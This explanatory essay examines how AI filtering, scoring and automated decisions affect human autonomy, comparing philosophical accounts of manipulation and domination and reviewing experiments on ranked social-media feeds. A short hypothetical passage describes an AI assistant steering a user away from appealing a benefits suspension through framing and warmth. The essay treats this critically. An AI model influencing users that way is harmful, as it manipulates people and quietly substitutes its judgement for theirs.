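# Human autonomy when AI filters information, predicts behaviour and makes decisions, and the rights to human review and redress

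## What do autonomy, filtering, prediction and automated decision-making mean?

Autonomy means governing one's own life by forming one's own aims and acting on them for reasons one can recognise as one's own. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects autonomy in several ways. It filters what people see by selecting which posts, news stories or products reach them and in what order. It predicts what people are like or what they will do, for example whether a claimant is honest or a borrower will repay. Chatbots give advice. In automated decision-making, a prediction wholly or almost wholly determines how an institution treats someone, such as whether she gets a loan, job, benefit or shift.

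Engineers call a machine autonomous when it runs without anyone steering it, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, call this functional autonomy and distinguish it from human autonomy, which includes the ability to judge which ends are worth pursuing. An increase in a machine's functional autonomy does not necessarily reduce human autonomy; for example, a car can drive itself without reducing its passenger's control over her life.

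### Capacity, exercise and right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation or other distorting forces. Roughly, autonomy concerns whether a person's desires are her own, while freedom concerns whether anything stops her from acting on them. The two ideas overlap, since some conceptions of "positive" freedom come close to autonomy.

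The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished four senses of "autonomy", which Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use in their work on algorithms in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*. First, autonomy can be the capacity to assess facts and reasons and to decide on that basis. Most adults meet this low threshold. Second, it can be the successful exercise of that capacity, which involves examining one's values and acting on them. A hostage still has the capacity but cannot exercise it. Third, it can be a personal ideal, though Feinberg warned against taking the ideal too far, because nobody chooses a native language or invents a society from scratch. Fourth, it can be a right to be treated by others as able to run one's own life and to make certain decisions without interference.

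Autonomy can be harmed in one of these senses but not in another. A benefits office that stops a payment by mistake doesn't reduce the claimant's capacity, but it obstructs her exercise of it and may violate her right. Handing every difficult decision to an assistant for years might weaken the capacity itself without violating anyone's right.

Autonomy can be local, covering one choice or one area of life, or global, covering a life as a whole. Rubel and colleagues imagine Ali, who runs her life much as she likes, except that her employer keeps assigning her projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for others. She has global autonomy but lacks local autonomy at work. They also imagine Bari, whose family and community fix nearly all her duties but leave her plenty of latitude in how she carries them out. She has local autonomy but lacks global autonomy. A single software recommendation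 rarely affects more than one small choice, so software would affect a life as a whole only if many recommendations added up or if it made a decision about something large, such as a home.

### Competence and authenticity

Most philosophical accounts of autonomy require both competence and authenticity. Competence is the ability to understand, weigh options and decide, and it includes self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity means having motives that are one's own rather than planted by someone else. Someone who cannot understand the terms of a loan lacks competence with respect to that loan. Someone who understands the terms and reasons well, but wants the loan only because an advertiser exploited her at a vulnerable moment, is competent, but it is doubtful that her motive is her own.

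Authenticity is the harder condition to pin down, and philosophers define it differently. In John Christman's version, as Rubel and colleagues describe it, a person's values are authentic if she would still accept them as part of her own life story, and would not feel alienated from them, after thinking long and hard about them and how she came to hold them.

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin explained autonomy in terms of endorsement. People have first-order desires (to smoke, to keep scrolling) and second-order desires about which of these should move them. On Frankfurt's account, a person acts of her own will when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her, so the standard example of failure is an addict who hates the addiction. Critics reply that manipulation may shape a person's second-order desires as much as her first-order ones, and that checking them against third-order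 desires starts a regress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin later dropped the demand for endorsement and required only the capacity to ask whether one endorses one's desires.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes accounts of autonomy based on responsiveness to reasons. On these accounts, a person governs herself only if her motives would change in response to a wide enough range of the reasons that actually exist. A weaker version requires only that she can revise her motives by reasoning from what she already believes and wants, even if some of those beliefs are false.

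Relational accounts, which feminist philosophers developed, explain autonomy partly through a person's relationships and social conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* divides them into causal accounts, in which upbringing and social conditions help or stunt the capacity for autonomy, and constitutive accounts, in which certain social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana, who holds a constitutive view, considers a wife who has no say in the family's major decisions, has thought about this, and finds the life wholly satisfying. Oshana denies that the wife is autonomous, because she lacks the actual power to direct her life. The standard objection is that this builds a favoured way of living into the definition of autonomy, so that a woman who freely and reflectively chooses deference cannot count as autonomous.

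Rubel and colleagues do not choose among the rival accounts of autonomy. They argue that the accounts agree about most real wrongs and differ mainly in how they explain them. That seems right for a person whom software has deceived or shut out of work. It is less helpful for the contented user, who spends hours a day on a feed and has no complaint, and much of the disagreement over feeds and chatbots is about such users. On a strict endorsement account, she is autonomous. On a reasons-responsive account, she may not be if the feed keeps her from seeing facts that ought to influence her. On a relational account, the answer depends on whether she could leave and who controls the terms on which she stays.

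### From data to outcome

The technical side is more uniform. It starts with data such as clicks, pauses, payments, addresses and old applications, much of which people supply without noticing. *Algorithmic Autonomy in Data-Driven AI* (Wang and Pea, 2024) traces how platforms collect and process these records, then infer things the person never disclosed, such as health, economic situation or likely performance at work. Drawing such inferences is called profiling, and the result is a profile. A model then turns the profile into a score, a number that estimates how likely something is, and the score leads to an outcome.

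A ranked feed is a stream of items that software orders by each user's expected reaction. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) relays a description by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray of how a platform builds one in four stages. The platform removes or flags posts that break its rules, narrows what may be millions of remaining items to about 500 candidates, scores each candidate, and then adjusts the order, for example so that one author does not fill the screen. Their simplified scoring formula gives the predicted chance of a like a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10. Expected viewing time also adds points. The chance that an item is clickbait has a weight of minus 10, and there are smaller penalties for fake accounts and low-quality news.

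An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. A user has a 30% chance of liking a friend's photograph, a 5% chance of commenting on it and a 1% chance of sharing it, so the photograph scores 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.55. She has a 10% chance of liking an angry video, a 10% chance of commenting on it and a 6% chance of sharing it, which gives 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.60 = 1.00. A 3% chance that the video is clickbait reduces its score by 0.30, to 0.70. If both would hold her attention equally long and neither incurs another penalty, the video ranks higher, although she is three times as likely to like the photograph.

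The percentages come largely from data about other people. Brown explains that the software essentially works out how similar users reacted to similar posts. The similarity may not match any group a person would recognise. For example, having recently bought a novelty sweater may count for more than age or gender. Insurers judge young drivers in much the same way, but a young driver knows which group she is in, while a user of the software may not.

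When an institution must say yes or no, it adds a threshold. Suppose a benefits office scores claims for fraud from 0 to 100 and stops payment above 80. Claims at 79 and 81 have almost the same score but opposite outcomes. If the office moved the threshold to 85, the claimant at 81 would keep her money, though nothing about her had changed. The threshold is therefore a policy choice about how much fraud to miss in order to flag fewer honest claimants (false positives). A feed needs no threshold when it ranks items, but few people scroll to the bottom, so an item ranked low enough is effectively excluded.

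### A day with four systems

Take an imaginary care assistant, Agnes, who works irregular shifts, receives help with her rent and hopes to train as a nurse.

A person stops for twelve seconds on a video in a ranked feed, and the next day the feed shows her more like it. Brown points out that she may have enjoyed the video, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, watched it with loathing, or been distracted by someone talking to her. The software logs the same twelve seconds in every case. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, Brown argues that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants to want, so a feed that runs on behaviour will tend to pull people away from the desires they endorse. He cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which 78% of participants set themselves binding limits on screen time without being paid to, and kept using them to the end. This is decent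 evidence that many people's habits differ from their considered wishes, but it does not show that ranking causes the difference.

Brown also thinks that feeds can help people understand themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after streaming services kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. But users seldom know why an item has appeared. If Agnes's feed fills with religious posts, she may take this as a sign of her own leanings when the posts were actually chosen because of her postcode.

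Mid-morning, Agnes learns by letter that the benefits office has suspended her rent support, because her uneven income resembles that of people who hid earnings in the past and her fraud score is over the threshold. She is honest, so she is a false positive. She never signed up for the fraud model, did not know it existed and cannot delete her score the way she can delete her feed. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of why organisations abandon algorithms, makes the same distinction between users and subjects. It found that algorithms in consumer products "fell" faster than those that governments and other organisations applied to people who may not have known about them.

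At lunch she asks an AI assistant whether to challenge the suspension or let it go and take on night shifts. It replies kindly, dwelling on how draining disputes can be, recommending rest, and mentioning the appeal in its last line. Every sentence may be true. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes two risks here. One is hidden influence through framing, order and warmth, which people do not resist because it does not feel like pressure. The other is substitution, in which the system gradually takes over judgements the user once made herself. In either case, her satisfaction or agreement does not show that the decision was hers. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on human-computer interaction, makes a similar distinction between material autonomy, which is real authority to decide and the practical means to use it, and perceived autonomy, which is the feeling of being free.

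In the evening, the nursing college rejects Agnes without giving reasons, after software has sorted the applications. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that an opaque decision harms people by hiding what they could change to get a different result next time. Agnes cannot tell whether to retake mathematics, gain another year's experience or correct a mistake in her file. She would be equally unable to plan even if the refusal were accurate.

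### Shaping a choice and deciding about a person

The feed and the assistant affect how Agnes chooses, whereas the benefits office and the college decide something about her directly, rather than by influencing her choices. Discussions of AI risk often group these together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a single heading, loss of human agency and autonomy, for both people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that reduce people's control.

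Software that shapes a person's choices and institutions that make decisions about her require different remedies. Where software shapes a choice, the useful protections improve how the person chooses: an explanation of why an item appeared, the ability to change the ranking or turn it off, a fair presentation of the alternatives, and rules against manipulation. An appeal would help Agnes little here, since no single ranking refused her anything. Where an institution decides about her, she cannot switch off its system, and better judgement or self-knowledge would not restore her rent support. She needs reasons, a review by someone with the power to change the result, an appeal, and compensation if she fell behind with the rent. European law reserves some of these protections for "solely automated" decisions, meaning those with serious effects that no human has meaningfully weighed.

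Individual appeals may still not be enough when wrong decisions are made in large numbers. Rubel and colleagues give the example of New York, where police made more than 4.4 million stops between 2004 and 2012. About half included a frisk for weapons, and 98.5% of the frisks found none. A single stop takes a few minutes, but on Oshana's account, living where the police may stop anyone at any time for little reason reduces people's autonomy even on days when they are not stopped. The same reasoning applies to a claimant whose payments depend on a score she cannot see or predict.

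Some systems filter information and make decisions about people at the same time. Wang and Pea mention job advertisements that platforms target at certain demographic groups and so withhold from others. For the people who see the advertisement, this is ordinary filtering. A woman outside the target group has in effect lost a chance at the job, but she has received no refusal that she could appeal against. Changing her feed settings will not help much if she does not know what is missing. Someone else with access to the platform's records would have to check who saw the advertisement and who did not.

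## When does an algorithm's influence on a choice wrong the person?

Other people influence nearly every choice a person makes. Parents pass on tastes, shops arrange their shelves, and a customer who takes the last seat at a bar leaves the next one to stand. Ordinary influence like this wrongs nobody. The philosopher Joseph Raz called an autonomous person only part author of his own life, since circumstances and other people always shape the rest. Anyone who claims that an algorithm has wronged someone must therefore identify something about its influence besides the fact that it changed what she did.

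Philosophers and lawyers have variously argued that an algorithm's influence wrongs a person because it is hidden, because it continuously adjusts to each user, because of the power behind it, or because it puts the person's reasons and plans at risk. Three cases involving Agnes, the care assistant, help to compare these answers. A feed orders posts to hold her attention for as long as possible. An online shop sells her vitamins and ticks "deliver every month" in advance, though she can untick it. An app reminds her each evening to take a walk, because she set it to do so.

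### Hidden exploitation of weaknesses

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuasion openly offers a person reasons. Coercion leaves her no acceptable alternative, and she nearly always knows it. Manipulation is hidden influence on her decision, usually through a weakness in how she reasons or feels.

On one view, a person governs herself only if she acts on reasons she can recognise as her own. She can take an attempt to influence her into account, and resist it, only if she knows about it. When the influence is hidden, someone else's purposes enter her decision without her knowledge. Hidden influence therefore violates her autonomy on this view, even when it leads to a better decision or the one she would have made anyway.

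They illustrate this with a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. Some friends parade martinis in front of her and she gives in. These friends have tempted her but not manipulated her, because she saw what they were doing. Other friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she stays sober. These friends have manipulated her, even though she agrees that staying sober is the better choice.

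The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. He asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that an influence is not hidden as long as people can rely on their usual assumptions about it. Smokers can tell why the warnings are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that smokers would turn to drink.

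Agnes's reminder passes this test easily. The shop's default probably passes too, because most shoppers can guess why a shop ticks the box. It would fail if the shop had learned that Agnes stops reading carefully after a night shift and ticked the box only then. Susser and colleagues draw a similar distinction for Uber's messages urging drivers to stay on the road. They do not count the messages as manipulative when the earnings target is arbitrary, but they would worry if Uber covertly matched the target to a driver's unpaid bills.

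The feed is harder to judge. Agnes knows roughly that the platform wants her attention, but she does not know which of her moods led it to show her a given video. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document describing how the company could detect when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". Susser and colleagues regard advertising aimed at such moments as plainly manipulative, though Facebook denied using the information that way. Such targeting would have been deliberate, but an ordinary feed may exploit a user's loneliness without anyone at the company having planned it. It may therefore not meet their definition of manipulation, which requires an intent to hide the influence.

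### Nudges that adapt to each user

Sunstein and the behavioural economist Richard Thaler popularised the word "nudge" for a feature of the setting that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. A cafeteria that puts fruit in front of the cake is nudging its customers. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) introduced that term for nudges that software continuously adjusts to each person.

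She compares a speed hump with Google Maps. A driver may ignore either. The hump is the same for everyone and slows ambulances as well as speeding cars, whereas the map recalculates as soon as a driver leaves the route. Data from this kind of software flow in three directions. The software adjusts what each person sees in response to that person's behaviour, the designer receives data to reuse elsewhere, and trends across the whole population affect what each person sees next. A single change can also reach millions of people at once. In a study published in 2014, Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether the emotions they saw affected what they posted.

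Yeung argues that clicking "accept" on a privacy policy cannot make hypernudging legitimate. In Yeung's view, many nudges bypass a person's judgement by exploiting flaws in reasoning, and hypernudging uses continuous personal data to make them far more powerful and harder to detect. Yeung adds that people have a right not to be deceived, which they do not waive by accepting a policy. This last claim is well supported in practice, since hardly anyone reads the policies. Yeung cites an estimate that reading them all would take a person 244 hours a year.

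Yeung allows that real disclosure could help. A cafeteria might put up a sign saying that it displays healthy food prominently to get more people to choose it. Customers who read the sign and stay can hardly complain of deception, especially if they could eat elsewhere. But Yeung thinks a feed designed to keep people logged in would remain troubling even with full disclosure and consent. She compares its users to gambling addicts and fears that they are slowly losing the capacity to shape their own lives. This part of her case is weaker because it depends on a claim about long-term effects that she supports with an analogy rather than measurements.

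A default that is the same for every customer is an ordinary nudge. It becomes a hypernudge if the shop continually tests which wording works best on Agnes. The feed is already a hypernudge. The walking reminder is one too if the app learns when she is most likely to get up from the sofa, yet few people would say that this wrongs her. Google Maps, Yeung's example of a hypernudge, takes drivers where they asked to go. Continuous adaptation makes an influence stronger, but whether that is objectionable depends on whose purpose the influence serves.

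### Exposure to unchecked power

Republican political philosophers, the best known of whom is Philip Pettit, define freedom as the absence of domination. ("Republican" here refers to a philosophical tradition, not the American party.) *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* gives the example of a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. He grants it, so nobody interferes with her, but the chapter argues that she is still unfree because her vote depends on his goodwill.

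On this argument, a person is unfree while someone else can interfere in her choices at will, whether or not he does. The owners of large platforms can change what users see whenever they like, and users have no effective way to restrain them, so users are unfree even when the feed serves them well. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, makes this kind of case about digital advertising and social media. Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, extends the idea beyond online platforms to seemingly harmless AI systems that people increasingly depend on for basic liberties.

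Acts of ranking that are trivial individually may still dominate a person when combined. Danaher (2019) makes this case in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life* using the idea of micro-domination, which he takes from Tom O'Shea's work on people with disabilities who rely on others to help them get up, eat and go out. No single decision by a carer is serious enough to take to court, but together the decisions have a major effect on a person's life. Danaher thinks software that selects a person's routes, news and films can have a similar cumulative effect. He also describes how Janet Vertesi, an expert on big data, tried to hide her pregnancy from online advertisers. She had to avoid using credit cards for anything related to the pregnancy and keep it off social media, and her behaviour ended up looking potentially criminal. Her story is good evidence that tracking is hard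 to escape, but it does not show that anyone controlled her choices.

The feed is the clearest case of domination if leaving it would make Agnes lose touch with friends or work. The shop has little power over her while other shops sell vitamins. The app's owner has some power over her because they can rewrite her reminder overnight, but she can easily delete it. These judgements depend on how easily she can leave and who can hold the owner to account, and very little on what the software shows her.

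This gives the account an advantage over theories concerned only with bad behaviour, since it covers a benevolent company that may not stay benevolent. But it also risks counting too much as domination. A corner shop can rearrange its shelves at will, so the account needs to specify how dependent people must be before the power to interfere with them counts as domination. Goldwater makes a more basic objection, arguing that the supposed examples of unfreedom without interference do involve interference, so the older liberal idea of freedom can explain them. If he is right, a complaint about a feed can still be valid, but it has to identify an interference.

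### A risk to reasons and projects

*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) starts from the difficulty of saying who, if anyone, intended an algorithm's influence on a person. In its example, Alice sees photographs of her friends at parties on a platform called Sharely, grows dissatisfied with her quiet evenings, and then buys concert tickets through an advertisement. The software has learned that people like her click on such advertisements after seeing such photographs. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions of its own, its employees may not have foreseen the result, and few would base an argument on the intentions of an algorithm.

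Dropping the requirement of intention altogether would make some innocent acts count as wrongs. Suppose Alice's friend Brandon happens to invite her to the concert while she is feeling insecure. His invitation has the same effect on her as the advertisement, but he has done nothing wrong. Graff therefore models the wrong on negligence. A landlord who exposes tenants to asbestos wrongs them whatever he intended, and nobody has to prove that a particular tenant's cancer came from the building.

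The argument relies on Graff's two conditions for an autonomous life. A person must be sufficiently responsive to reasons, and she must choose among them in a way that fits her wider commitments and plans. Companies train feeds to increase viewing time and clicks without regard to either condition, and the resulting software is good at detecting passing moods. Feeds therefore predictably put both conditions at risk. Imposing a predictable risk to autonomy when one could refrain is wrong unless something outweighs it, so companies that run such feeds wrong their users.

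The second condition covers cases that an account based on deception would miss. Graff describes a man who decides, after long thought, to give his limited charity budget to nature conservation. An acquaintance who knows this then describes starving children to him in vivid detail. Their hunger is a genuine reason to give, but the acquaintance is drawing him away from a considered decision. Alice had similarly planned to spend her evenings learning French. Going to one concert would do little harm to that plan. But if the feed exploits her insecurity every evening to get her to go out, she may never learn French, even though she has some reason for each outing. Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature might help her judge a single advertisement, but it would not protect her plan.

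On Graff's account, the feed puts Agnes at risk and the reminder supports a project she already has. The shop's default falls between them. If she receives a second pack of vitamins because she missed a ticked box, she has acted for no reason, but one purchase hardly affects her life as a whole. Graff's account matches most people's judgement of the three cases better than the other accounts do. It also requires the most evidence, because the case against any real feed depends on that feed's measured effects. Doctors measured the danger of asbestos, whereas Graff offers his examples as illustrations and acknowledges that research on social media and self-esteem is inconclusive.

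### The defence of filters and nudges

None of the four accounts depends on an objection to filtering itself, which would fail because there is too much material for people to see all of it. Defenders of filters begin with this point. Yeung cites figures from 2015 showing that the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300. Graff objects instead to training software to maximise viewing time, which a platform can avoid even though it has to put posts in some order.

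Good filters can also extend choice. Danaher notes that a person facing ten million randomly arranged films might never choose one, although experiments have produced conflicting results on how much an excess of options impairs choice. He uses software that blocks distracting software while he writes, and he credits a running app with keeping him going through wind and rain to a personal best. These examples show that continuous or personal steering is not wrong in itself, which counts against the broadest reading of Yeung. They are consistent with Graff's account, since both tools help Danaher do what he had already decided to do. Republicans could still object that a useful service can leave its owner with too much power.

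Thaler and Sunstein's best-known defence of nudging is that no neutral arrangement exists. A cafeteria has to put the cake somewhere, and its position will affect how much people eat. Danaher adds that the Catholic Church once shaped the choices of many Europeans throughout the day and throughout their lives, and that modern Europeans probably have more varied options. This is a sound reply to anyone who compares algorithms with an imaginary world free of influence. It is less effective against Susser and colleagues, because an arrangement that can't be neutral can still influence people openly. The vitamin shop could also leave both boxes empty and make Agnes pick one. As for domination, the comparison with the Church shows at most that the problem is old. Danaher himself concludes that something may have changed, mainly because software now adjusts faster than people can notice and resist.

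The remaining reply is that people may endorse an influence once they know about it. This is a good answer to the charge of hidden influence if they know beforehand. Someone who understands how her feed works and keeps using it is no longer being deceived. Endorsement afterwards is a weaker defence. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better. If a decorator had secretly steered him towards the right sofa, liking it would not give him back the choice. Endorsement does not answer the charge of domination, since the wife in the voting example might be perfectly content to ask her husband and still be dominated.

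### When the system has changed what a person wants

Endorsement faces a deeper problem if the influence has also changed the standards by which a person judges it. *Freedom*, a post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains Pettit's argument that if freedom meant only having no desires frustrated, a prisoner could become free by learning to want whatever the warden allows. Philosophers call such desires adapted preferences.

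Suppose that after a year on Sharely, Alice has given up French and says that she prefers concerts. She may have discovered that she loves live music, or the feed may have worn down an ambition that mattered to her until she stopped missing it. She would be equally satisfied in either case, so we cannot tell from her satisfaction whether the platform wronged her.

Teachers and friends change what people want all the time, so it would be absurd to discount every preference that someone else helped to form. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* describes a person who grows up in a closed religious community with little outside information and who, as an adult, has the means to leave but doesn't want to. According to the paper, this person lacks an important kind of freedom. The paper also warns against using the example to diagnose false consciousness in real people, with good reason,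 since anyone could use such a diagnosis to overrule choices they dislike.

Graff's coherence condition is of limited help here, because once Alice's plans have changed, her evenings at concerts fit them perfectly. He recognises that constant diversion may erode a commitment itself, but he leaves the question of identity to others. Under John Christman's test, it matters how she came to have the desire, but she would have to reflect on it with attitudes that the feed may also have altered. The republican account avoids this difficulty because it concerns the company's power over her, not her preferences. That may be enough to justify regulating the company, but it does not establish whether the love of concerts is her own.

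We can reduce the uncertainty by also asking what Alice said she wanted before she joined, whether she had real alternatives, whether the company concealed what it was doing, and whether her new taste lasts through some months away from the feed. But her earlier wishes do not automatically deserve more authority than her present ones. Agnes may have set her walking reminder out of guilt in January and later lost interest for good reasons. An app that keeps pressing her to walk would then be serving a goal she no longer has.

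## Do ranked feeds change what people see and think, and does switching them off help?

Whether a feed puts someone's reasons and plans at risk depends largely on how its ranking affects that person. Researchers have studied this by changing people's feeds and measuring the effects on their behaviour and opinions. Ranking changed what people saw in all of these experiments, but it changed their political opinions in only some. The European Union (EU) and China have given users a right to switch off personalised ranking. How much that right helps depends on whether people use it and what effects the ranking has already had by the time they do.

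### How a feed puts one post above another

As in the earlier example of the photograph and the angry video, the software weights the estimated chance of each reaction and adds up the results. Take a simpler feed that counts only clicks and replies:

score = P(click) + 10 × P(reply)

P is the estimated probability. Post A is a clear guide to nursing courses. Agnes has a 20% chance of clicking on it and a 1% chance of replying, so it scores 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.30. Post B is a quarrel about nurses' pay. She has a 10% chance of clicking on it and a 4% chance of replying, so it scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.50. B would come first even if Agnes thought A was far more worth seeing, because the formula has no term for that opinion.

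The order depends on the weight given to replies. If that weight is w, A scores 0.20 + 0.01w and B scores 0.10 + 0.04w, so they are equal when w is about 3.3. An engineer who lowered the weight from 10 to 3 would put A on top without any new information about Agnes.

Real ranking formulas have many more terms. X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026) and updated it in May. According to X (2026), the ranking model is adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by the AI company xAI. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the software gathers a few thousand posts, predicts about sixty reactions to each and shows 35 of the posts. The predicted chance of a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post minus 234.

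The formula multiplies these weights by predictions about one viewer and does not count the reports a post has already received, so some people were wrong to conclude from the figures that one report cancels out 468 likes. If the model predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that Agnes will report a post, the post loses 0.234 points, about as much as it would gain from a 47% chance that she will like it.

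The software then multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if Agnes does not follow the account, and by 0.625 if it is the author's second post. Someone at X also decided to give more weight to conversations between friends. If Agnes and a friend follow each other, the weight on replies to the friend's original posts rises from 5 to 20, so a 4% chance that she will reply adds 0.80 points instead of 0.20.

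The company can change any of these numbers at any time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that platforms often adjust their weights, and that Twitter had already revised its own once after first publishing them in 2023. An experiment on a feed therefore measures a version that the company may since have replaced.

### What ranking adds to the accounts people follow

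Twitter and Facebook originally showed the newest posts first, and researchers usually compare ranked feeds with this chronological order. In a long experiment, Twitter kept nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used these accounts as a control group and found that ranking boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied.

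*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared the ranked and chronological feeds of the same Twitter users at the same moment. Ranking concentrated attention on fewer accounts, much of it because of the extra exposure it gave Elon Musk, the platform's owner. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the ranked feed contained less news than the chronological one, although ranking may also have made the remaining news more politically moderate.

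None of this shows whether users would have picked the same posts themselves. Someone who sees many angry posts may like angry posts. To find out what users wanted, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all of these in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

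Milli and colleagues found that tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger than those from the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely ratings usually vary, and researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Readers wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more overall, by 0.06, but when the tweets were political, they wanted the ranked ones less, by 0.18.

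This is fairly direct evidence for Brown's claim that a feed built on behaviour drifts away from what people endorse, at least on politics, but not that people dislike ranking in general. The participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall, and they had to consider tweets they might normally have scrolled past. Economists also tend to trust what people do over what they say, since survey answers may reflect what people think they ought to want.

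Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same tweets, putting first the ones the person had said they wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked one, but it was less partisan mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards their opponents stayed about the same. A feed like this would do well on an endorsement account of autonomy, but it might do worse on a reasons-responsive account if it kept good opposing arguments from the reader. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets partly solved this problem, because it reduced hostility without increasing people's exposure to their own side. The researchers also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with thousands might find civil opponents whom the reader would be glad to hear from.

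### Switching the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election, and the results came out in 2023. Academics ran them with Meta, which owns both platforms. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not censor the findings.

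In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random share of consenting users a chronological feed for three months. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average American user, while those switched to the chronological feed spent 37% more. Removing the ranking therefore cut time on the platform by about a fifth.

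The Facebook users saw large changes in their feeds, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics. Uncivil posts fell by 43%, from about 3% of the feed. Political posts rose by 15%, and posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, though from a base of only 2.6%. None of this measurably changed how extreme users' political positions were, how much they disliked supporters of the other party (affective polarisation) or how much they knew about politics.

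Two related experiments also found little effect on opinions. In one, researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. Participants knew less about the news as a result, and their political attitudes did not detectably change. In the other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers showed about 23,000 users less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Participants saw fewer uncivil posts but did not become less extreme or less hostile to the other side.

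The lower share of untrustworthy content in the ranked feed may reflect unusual conditions during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, noted that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranked feed during that period, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. In separate data from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% around then. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one (the same gap as the 69% increase, which uses the ranked feed as the baseline). Much of that difference may therefore have come from measures that Meta later withdrew. This is a good reason not to credit Facebook's everyday ranking with protecting people from misinformation, but it does not show that everyday ranking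 would have changed anyone's opinions.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed just one in the experiment they describe in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which *Science* published in November 2025. They wrote a browser extension that intercepted a user's ranked feed on X and sent it to their server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension could move any political post that had at least four of these features.

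The researchers ran the experiment in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. It lasted ten days, and the extension did not change the order of posts for the first three. One group then saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, and another saw 23% more than its own. The day after the study ended, participants rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 points colder than theirs.

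Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the usual growth in hostility between the parties. This comparison makes two points sound like a lot because hostility has grown slowly. The estimates are also imprecise, with a plausible range for the warmer group of nearly zero to about four points. Participants reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through a calmer feed, but these effects had disappeared by the end of the study. Nobody measured whether the change in warmth lasted for weeks.

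Still, because the researchers randomised the order of posts and left the rest of the platform alone, this is strong evidence that the order itself can affect how people feel about each other. The study is also relevant to the worry about hidden influence, since 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The calmer feed did not measurably reduce the time people spent on the site, although a larger study might find a small reduction.

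### Switching the ranking on

Nearly all of these studies removed or altered a ranked feed that people had used for years. If most of the effect of ranking occurs early on, such experiments may miss it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* by also switching ranking on for people who did not use it.

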